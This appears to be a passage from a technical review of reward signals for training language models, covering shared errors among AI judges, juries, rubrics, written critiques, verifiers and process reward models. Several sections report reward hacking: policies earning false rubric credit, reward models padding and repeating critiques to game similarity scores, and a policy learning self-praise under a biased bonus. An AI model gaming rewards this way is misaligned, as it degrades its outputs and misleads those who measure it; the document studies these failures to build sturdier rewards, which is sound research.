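Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model only with others in its group from different developers. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not seem to explain it.

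Part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys in the benchmarks. As models improve, these faults make up a larger share of their apparent errors, and good models will tend to give the same correct answer to a question with a faulty key. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the judges' errors are independent with variance 1, and the reference also has noise of variance 1, the measured correlation between judges will be 0.5 even though the true correlation is zero.

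Their solution is to use two references whose mistakes are independent, such as an automatic check and a separate judge. Researchers measure one judge's errors against the first reference and the other judge's against the second, so the same noise no longer appears in both sets of errors. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues did this, so although the trend is well documented, its size is uncertain.

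### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research had found that language models favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Some public rankings guard against it by excluding the judge from the models being ranked. Goel and colleagues tested whether this was enough. They had nine judges decide whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without showing them the reference answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to the models it judged and how accurate those models really were.

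Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's score and how closely its errors resembled the judge's ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

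This can happen without the judge recognising a familiar style. In a related test, Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key for other models. The key marked those models right when they repeated the judge's mistakes and wrong when they correctly answered questions the judge had missed. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Training a policy on such a judge's verdicts would not penalise the mistakes the policy and judge share.

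### A different kind of judge

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three inexpensive language models that reason before answering (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They had the judges evaluate essays, chatbot replies and other texts from seven benchmarks against specific criteria, then compared the verdicts with human ones.

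Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts with graded scales, 84 in total. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced an estimated repeat rate of 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. This baseline already allows for general habits such as marking too harshly, so the excess reflects shared mistakes about particular texts.

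More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The original three language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, compared with 47.9% expected. However, the Decider is itself a fine-tuned language model, and some of its training labels came from a closely related model to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. For 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, the human label combined several people's ratings, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those 72 cases. The judges also all tended to give lower marks than people did. Human raters gave essays by English learners one of the top two grades 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the three language models each did so at most 4.2% of the time. Marking every answer down by the same amount wouldn't change which one best-of-n selects,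 but shared mistakes about particular answers would.

These shared errors limit the value of a cascade, where a better judge takes over when a cheap one is unsure. A cascade can be more accurate than the second judge alone only if the first judge keeps some cases that it gets right and the second would get wrong. The best cascades that started with Jev had at most 14 such cases in any of the seven sets. With the inexpensive language models as second judges, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The cascades did save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. A jury's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the jury's most accurate member.

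### From other tasks to preference labels

How often judges share errors depends on the task. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. But these items had labels such as "contradiction", so they probably weren't preference pairs.

Hossain and colleagues studied preference pairs and found that their main panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. For the same judges, the figure was 3.36 on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The average correlation between judges' errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across 68 selections of judges.

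Errors are much more highly correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing the events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Ten judges with errors this similar would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

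There is good reason not to apply this figure to preference labels. Spiro defines a forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The three models' errors on a question therefore all include the same outcome, which by itself raises their correlation. Three forecasters who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although none had made a mistake. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models may well be unusually alike. Still, developers who want to know how many independent votes a panel of preference judges provides should measure this on preference pairs.

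### When a mixed jury helps

In 2024 Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single expensive judge with a jury of smaller, more varied ones. Rao and Callison-Burch cite this work as evidence that juries drawn from different companies can reduce bias. That fits the evidence on shared errors if the bias is specific to one model family. Suppose three judges from different families each add 0.6 points to answers from their own family and nothing to others. Using one judge would give its family a 0.6-point advantage, while averaging all three would reduce this to 0.2. If all three judges also add 0.6 points to long answers, averaging does not reduce that bias.

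A jury also makes sense when developers don't know which judge is best. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their juries with the most accurate member, which they could identify only because they had human labels. Without labels, a developer might pick the worst judge, and a jury offers some protection against that. The members should be about equally accurate, or the weaker ones may outvote a better judge.

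Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger language models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when its errors before training were less like the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This gives some support for choosing AI labellers whose errors differ, although the tasks had known correct answers and the experiment didn't test resistance to optimisation.

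The benefit is least certain when a policy trains against the jury for a long time, as the maths experiment with four evaluators shows. Developers can't rely on agreement among the judges to decide when to stop training. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses a similar problem in fact-checking, where a panel may unanimously accept a false claim. Its method estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same errors and sends those claims to be checked against outside evidence.

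## Written criteria, critiques and automatic checks

A jury puts the same question to several judges. Developers can also break the question into parts by asking for a separate score on each attribute, such as accuracy or relevance, instead of asking which answer is better overall. They can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a judge decide whether an answer meets each one. They can also ask for a written critique of what is wrong with an answer. For some properties, such as whether code runs correctly, they can use a verifier instead of a judge.

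Using written criteria, critiques and automatic checks together should in principle make a reward harder to exploit, because a policy has to satisfy several checks instead of one. Whether it does in practice depends on how developers combine the results, what the criteria leave out, and whether one model does all the scoring.

### Scores for separate attributes

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark three kinds of error in long answers: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. They trained one reward model for each kind and added the three scores with adjustable weights. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs, and workers agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

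Policies trained this way did better on all three kinds of error than policies trained on overall preferences. But two of the reward models also scored single sentences or parts of sentences, so the policy also got feedback on where its errors were. Such feedback can help a lot even with only one attribute. In a separate test on toxicity alone, scoring after every sentence instead of once at the end lowered toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081.

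Wu and colleagues also found that their three reward models conflicted with one another. An extra paragraph may fill a gap in an answer but make the answer less relevant, so whether the policy learns to add it depends on how the three rewards are weighted.

### Adding up scores or requiring a pass

The most common way to combine criteria is a weighted sum. If c_j is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

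$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The alternative is a required pass, which sets the reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion.

A rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. Suppose answer A calculates the full amount and recommends giving all of it, while answer B states the safe dose and briefly explains why it is lower. The table shows their scores on five of the rubric's seven items.

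| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Weighted sum** | | 10/19 = 0.53 | 9/19 = 0.47 |
| **Weighted sum, safe dose required** | | 0 | 0.47 |

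The weighted sum is higher for the answer that could harm the patient. Raising the weight of the safe-dose criterion from 5 to 7 would reverse this result, but with a longer rubric, a dangerous answer could still score higher by meeting more of the minor criteria.

Required passes also have drawbacks. If the judge wrongly fails an answer on a required item, the answer loses its whole reward. Strict rules can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose an answer must meet ten criteria, and the policy has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. On average, only one answer in 1,024 will pass, so in more than 98% of groups of 16, every answer will score zero. A weighted sum would still separate an answer that meets seven criteria from one that meets four. Requiring a few essentials and adding up the rest is often a sensible compromise, although some methods are stricter. For example,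 *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) rejects a whole solution if the judge finds any of the listed errors.

### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models were shown a reference answer for each prompt and wrote the criteria. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to score answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy during training. In one version, it judged each criterion separately, and a formula added up the results. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

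The single score, which used the criteria to inform one judgement instead of splitting it up, worked best overall. Compared with scores from a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Some of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, training with a judge given only the prompt and answer produced a score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer as well raised the score to 31.7%, while giving it a rubric written without a reference raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference reached 35.9%, about the same as a rubric written by people (34.8%). Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

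The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. A language model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned these into yes/no questions weighted by importance. Each item's score was the average of 25 ratings from 0 to 100 by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge. If a program could check an item exactly, the method averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. The weighted total decided which of two answers to prefer, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these preferences with DPO.

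The table compares this with other sources of preferences on two tests of instruction-following.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, four fixed attributes | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

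The judge's preferences improved the model on both tests when the judge had a checklist and made it worse when it didn't. That is fairly strong evidence for prompt-specific criteria, though the programs may account for part of the difference. The result is also specific to one kind of task, since both tests measure whether answers obey explicit constraints, which are what a checklist spells out. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklists.

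In early trials, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team responded by requiring in every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

### Written critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train these models only on whether the choice was right. But with only two options, a model can choose correctly by guessing or for a bad reason.

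*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' critiques with human ones. When the models chose the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques were judged flawed 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% and those of a specialised 7-billion-parameter model 44%. These figures may be too high, since a critique that identified a real fault the human hadn't mentioned would count as flawed.

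Their remedy is to reward good critiques as well as correct choices. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

where R_process is 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much this matters. The rule combines a required pass with a sum, since a critique earns nothing unless the choice is right. When the team removed that condition, accuracy fell.

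The team first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The reward models learned to game this reward by writing too many criticisms, which raised recall but lowered accuracy on benchmarks. The team therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. If the human makes two points and the model makes ten, including those two, recall is 100% but precision is 20%, so the F1 score is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the reward.

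Written feedback gave the models more to learn from, but they could also exploit the measure of similarity. In longer runs, they began to repeat the same criticism, and the process reward rose unreasonably while the reward for correct choices fell. The AI system measuring similarity may have counted each copy as another match. The team changed that system's instructions so that it checked for repetition first.

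Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, the team trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward and kept updating it during training. In a preliminary experiment, the team rewarded critiques only on the pairs that had human ones, and rewarded choices alone on the others. This worked worse than not rewarding critiques at all, which the team attributes to conflicting reward signals.

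The full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The best-of-n results are more relevant to brittleness. On HumanEval+, a set of coding problems marked by unit tests, the policy solved 77.1% without selection. When a reward model trained only on choices picked from eight answers, the score fell to 75.0%. When the reward model trained on critiques did the picking, the score rose to 86.0%. The unit tests played no part in the selection, so this is good evidence that critiques made the reward model more robust, at least under light optimisation. On maths problems both reward models helped, and the gap between them was under two points.

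### Automatic checks and mixed rewards

Verifiers make different mistakes from judges because they check a narrow property and ignore everything else. A confident tone or an extra page of explanation can sway a judge but has no effect on a unit test. A verifier goes wrong when the property it checks differs from the one developers care about. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tested, and an exact-match rule may reject "one half" because the answer key has "0.5". Judges can easily recognise that those two answers are equal, but they struggle with simple questions about the text itself, such as whether it contains the letter R at least three times. A program can answer such questions with certainty.

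Requiring answers to pass both a judge and a verifier can remove many errors. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of bad answers and the verifier accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of bad answers will pass both. Replacing the verifier with a second judge that makes the same errors as the first would still let 20% through. Requiring both checks also rejects more good answers. If each check independently rejects 10% of them, 19% will fail at least one. Optimisation will also push the policy towards bad answers that pass both checks, so the share that passes may rise above 2%.

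The checklist method loses some of this advantage because it averages the program's score with the judge's. If a program gives an answer 0 for breaking a rule but the judge gives it 90, the item gets 45, so the judge's error still counts for half the score even though the program has already settled the question. A language model also wrote the programs, so if it misunderstood the instruction, the checklist and the program may contain the same mistake.

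*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training a large commercial model to follow instructions with a reward that combined fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences and an AI critic. Performance on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and the team saw no clear evidence of reward hacking up to roughly 1,000 training steps. The team attributes this to the robustness of the mixed reward. However, the report describes no training run that left out the rules, the reward model or the critic, so any one of them could be mainly responsible for the result. The team did run such comparisons for other choices, such as how to calculate the loss on coding tasks.

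*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which verifiers and rubrics together did better than either alone. The study used verifiers for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, so the gain may come from training on a wider range of tasks rather than from different checks correcting each other's mistakes on the same answer.

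### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

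To measure false credit, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it kept improving with the stronger judge.

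The judges typically gave false credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. This fits the evidence that different rubric judges share errors.

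A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the starting model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

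This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had a similar difficulty with negative criteria. Removing them from the rubrics didn't change the policy's score, and the researchers suspected that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

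HealthBench is a poor test for this problem because about three-quarters of its weight also rewards the presence of content. That is why its scores could keep rising while the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the starting model. This is another reason to be careful with the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is a correlation. They also used AI judges for the reference verdicts. Still, the contrast between the panel's two verdicts is hard to attribute to the choice of judges, because the same judges gave both.

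### Many criteria, one judge

If one model scores all twenty items in a rubric, they may be closer to one source of feedback than to twenty. Adding criteria averages out the judge's random errors on single items, but it doesn't remove a bias towards the answer as a whole, just as averaging over several judges doesn't remove an error they share. If a confident tone raises the chance of passing each item by 10 percentage points, it raises the expected reward by 0.10 whether the rubric has five items or fifty. Asking the judge about each item 25 times doesn't remove this bias either. Scoring all the criteria in a single call, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, could make the problem worse if the verdict on one item influences the next.

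Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added such a bias to test its effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. They tried four features on two datasets. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The policy that learned to praise itself on medical prompts scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

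On the instruction-following dataset, hacking began at about step 116 for favoured words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common. A run can therefore show no sign of hacking for hundreds of steps before it begins, which is a reason for caution about GLM-4.5's clean record up to step 1,000. However, the bonus was probably larger than most natural biases, so hacking may have been more severe here than it usually is.

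One proposed defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This should make it harder for the policy to exploit the wording of any one item, but the judge's bias towards an answer is the same whichever items remain. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts, which could help with missing penalties but wouldn't change the judge. Using different kinds of checker for different criteria would reduce the effect of the bias directly. If programs that ignore tone scored half the items, the advantage of a confident tone would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

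## Scoring intermediate reasoning: what a step score means and where its labels come from

Most rubrics and unit tests judge a finished answer. If a ten-step solution ends in the wrong number, a failing grade doesn't show where it went wrong, and if it ends in the right number, a pass can hide a false step. An outcome reward model, which scores only the finished answer, has the same limitation. A process reward model scores every step, given the problem x and the steps so far:

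$$r_i = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

Step scores could make a reward harder to exploit, because a policy would have to get its reasoning right as well as its answer. Whether they do depends on what the scores measure, and researchers have trained process reward models to predict quite different things.

### Three meanings of a step score

A step can score well because it is correct, because it makes success more likely, or because it follows a required procedure. A good step usually meets all three criteria, but they can lead to different scores for a mistake that the solver later fixes.

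Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pens and sells 30 pens. The task is to find how many are left, and the instructions require finding the total before subtracting. A language model finishes the solution eight times from each step.

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 150 | Follows the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | No | 5 of 8 | Yes |
| Check: 150 + 30 = 180, so there were 180 pens | Yes | 8 of 8 | Yes |
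| 180 − 30 = 150 | Yes | 8 of 8 | Yes |

A person checking for correctness marks the first step wrong. Five of the eight continuations correct the error and reach the right answer, so a score based on future success is 5/8, or 0.625. Someone checking only the procedure passes the step, because the solver tried to find the total first.

A score of 0.625 shows whether the step helped only when compared with the success rate before it. If seven of eight continuations would have succeeded from the problem alone, the slip reduced the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.625. Some methods therefore score the change in the success rate instead of the rate itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a logically correct step isn't necessarily more likely to lead to the right answer. They also describe two methods, BiRM and DuaShepherd,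 that predict correctness and future success separately.

Researchers who agree to score steps for correctness may still treat the steps after a mistake differently. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first significant error, meaning a step with incorrect reasoning or one that the solver would have to revise to reach the right solution. Every later step also counted as incorrect, so in the pen problem, the step that repairs the mistake would be marked wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers biological protocols, does not automatically mark steps after an error as wrong. Other teams discard everything after the first error, so their reward models' training data contains no repairs labelled as good.

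### People and AI judges

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to maths problems, and most of the solutions are incorrect. Labellers marked steps as good, neutral or bad.

Human labellers overlook errors and apply different standards. To work on PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from this that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. But 75% was the minimum for admission, so the actual error rate could be well below a quarter.

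AI judges are cheaper, but their accuracy depends heavily on the information they get. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model find the first bad step in solutions to multiple-choice questions, given the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with the judge on 83% of those it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Without the definitions and the right answer, agreement on the same two groups fell to 7% and 62%.

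Much of the judge's apparent skill therefore came from the extra information. Knowing the answer may also make a judge too lenient towards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. The judge was told to count a step as bad if it was hard to verify, so the labels partly measure how clearly a solution is written.

Some kinds of step are also harder to judge than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) used an AI judge to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering. Human checkers agreed with 84% of its labels on a sample of 50 solutions. In a separate check against a more advanced model, agreement was almost perfect on answer steps (a kappa of 0.82) and moderate on search steps (0.52). It was barely above chance (0.12) on intermediate reasoning, which is what a process reward model is supposed to score. However, reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that check, and they were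 judged on whether they added useful new information, which is rather subjective.

*SCAN* (2025) describes training a small reward model on a large judge's labels as distilling the judge's ability to detect errors. The small model can also learn to miss the kinds of errors the judge misses.

### Sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) avoids human step labels by using continuations, as in the pen problem. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The labels were evidently good enough to be useful, since training Mistral-7B with the resulting step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set.

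Labels based on continuations can be wrong in both directions. Suppose developers count a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If the model recovers from a mistake only one time in five, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step will usually be marked correct. On a very hard problem, the model may reach the right answer from a correct step only one time in ten. All eight continuations will then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the correct step will be marked wrong.

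The problem remains when the label is the proportion of successes. If five of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.625, with a standard error of about 0.17. More continuations would reduce this error, but the score would still depend on the ability of the model writing them. A stronger model corrects more mistakes, so the same wrong step would get a higher score.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how many of the eight continuations must succeed for a step to be labelled correct. The most lenient rule, which requires only one, worked best. A stricter rule would catch more mistakes that are easy to repair, but it would also mark more good steps as wrong on hard problems.

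*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a check of sampled labels for a different task, writing tests that expose bugs in code. People inspected 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Examples averaged three steps, so if the errors were independent, only about 72% of examples would have every label right. Because people were correcting existing labels rather than starting from scratch, they may have let some mistakes stand.

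Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a step near the middle, then searches the later half if continuations from there succeed and the earlier half if they fail. Ten steps need about four tests, or 32 continuations. If a continuation repairs a mistake, though, the search can look for the first error too late in the solution.

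### Labels from planners, proof checkers and tools

For some problems, a program can label steps exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or the Tower of Hanoi. At each point in a puzzle, their method samples several possible actions and labels them using a planner, a program that finds the shortest solution. The method then takes an optimal action and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

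An action that breaks the rules scores 0. One that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, and one the solver will have to undo scores 0.5. A valid action that isn't on any shortest route scores 0.75, and an optimal one scores 1. The method produced about 985,000 labelled steps from nearly 15,000 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle.

The planner sorts actions into these categories almost without error, but the score for each category is a design choice. Nothing in the puzzle implies that an action the solver must undo should score twice as much as one that makes the goal unreachable. The scale also combines correctness with progress, since a legal move can score anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Also, few everyday tasks have rules that a planner can read.

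A proof written in ordinary language must be translated into a formal language before a computer can check it. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, one such language. One step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation named the relevant theorem in a form that Lean's library didn't accept, so the method marked the step as wrong.

Labels based on running tools have similar errors. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for scientific problems that involve web searches and code. They automatically failed any step whose search returned nothing or whose code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds. This rule can fail a scientifically sound calculation because it is slow, and it misses irrelevant steps that run quickly. To catch those, the team also sampled continuations from the steps that ran and had an AI judge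 check whether the solver had chosen the right tool and used its output properly. The tool results gave the judge facts it might otherwise have got wrong. This matters because GPT-5-Mini, a general-purpose judge, was much less accurate on steps that called tools than on other steps.

### Learning step scores from final answers

The easiest labels to get are final answers, since many datasets already include the correct ones. But it is hard to tell which step caused a wrong answer. If developers average the step scores and train the average to predict whether the answer is correct, every step gets equal credit or blame.

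Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. The obvious way to apply this is to have the model predict p_t, the probability that the solution contains an error by step t, and train the largest p_t to predict whether the final answer is wrong. In their trials, this quickly turned the process reward model into an outcome reward model. By the last step, the model has the entire solution as input, so it can predict the outcome there without learning anything useful about earlier steps.

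Their solution is a weighted average that favours the steps most likely to be wrong:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature α sets how strongly the average favours steps with high error probabilities. With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and α at 0.2, the third step gets 94% of the weight and the result is 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.8 and well above the plain average of 0.33. Every step keeps some weight, so training can't completely ignore the early steps. Jia and colleagues report that this method was better at finding errors than other methods that use only final answers.

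But a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. The pen solution ends in 150, so this method labels all its steps correct, including 12 × 15 = 170. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter maths model and found that a substantial share contained faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. Labels based on final answers are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where checking the steps matters most.

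### Rubrics for following a procedure

In medicine, how someone reaches a diagnosis matters as well as whether it is right. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based practice: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. An AI judge checked each step against only the criteria that applied to it. For example, a search step had to find relevant evidence, and a final answer had to include a review of the reasoning.

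During training, each step's reward signal combined the usual one for the final answer with a small one for the procedure:

$$A_{i,k}=A^{\text{outcome}}_i+\lambda A^{\text{process}}_{i,k}$$

Here i is the solution, k is the step and λ was 0.05. The process term compared a step with others that the policy had generated in a similar situation, so a search step was scored mainly against other search steps.

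The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for policies that started training without worked examples.

| Reward | 1.7-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and one procedure score per solution | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and a procedure score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The benchmarks have known answers, so the gains don't depend on the judge that supplied the reward. The criteria helped much more when the reward went to individual steps than when it was spread over the whole solution. The advantage over final-answer rewards was smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points, when the policies first learned from worked examples.

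Following a procedure doesn't make a step true. A policy could cite a relevant trial, discuss its limitations and still misread the result. Rubric-based step scores also have the usual weaknesses of rubrics.

### Keeping labels when two sources agree

Sampled continuations and AI judges produce different labelling errors. If a step contains a slip that is easy to repair, continuations can still reach the right answer and the step is scored as correct, but a judge reading it may notice the slip. A judge may accept a false claim that sounds plausible, but the error can still show up if every continuation from that step fails. When both methods place the first error at the same step, that label is therefore more likely to be right than a label from either method alone.

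Suppose that sampling correctly identifies the first error in 60% of ten-step solutions and a judge does so in 70%, counting "none" as the correct answer when a solution has no errors. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, both are right on 42% of solutions and make the same mistake on only 1.2%. Keeping only the solutions on which they agree would leave 43% of the data, with 97% of the labels right. The labels would be less accurate if the two methods tended to make the same mistakes. For example, if both were right on 45% of solutions but made the same mistake on 15%, a quarter of the retained labels would be wrong.

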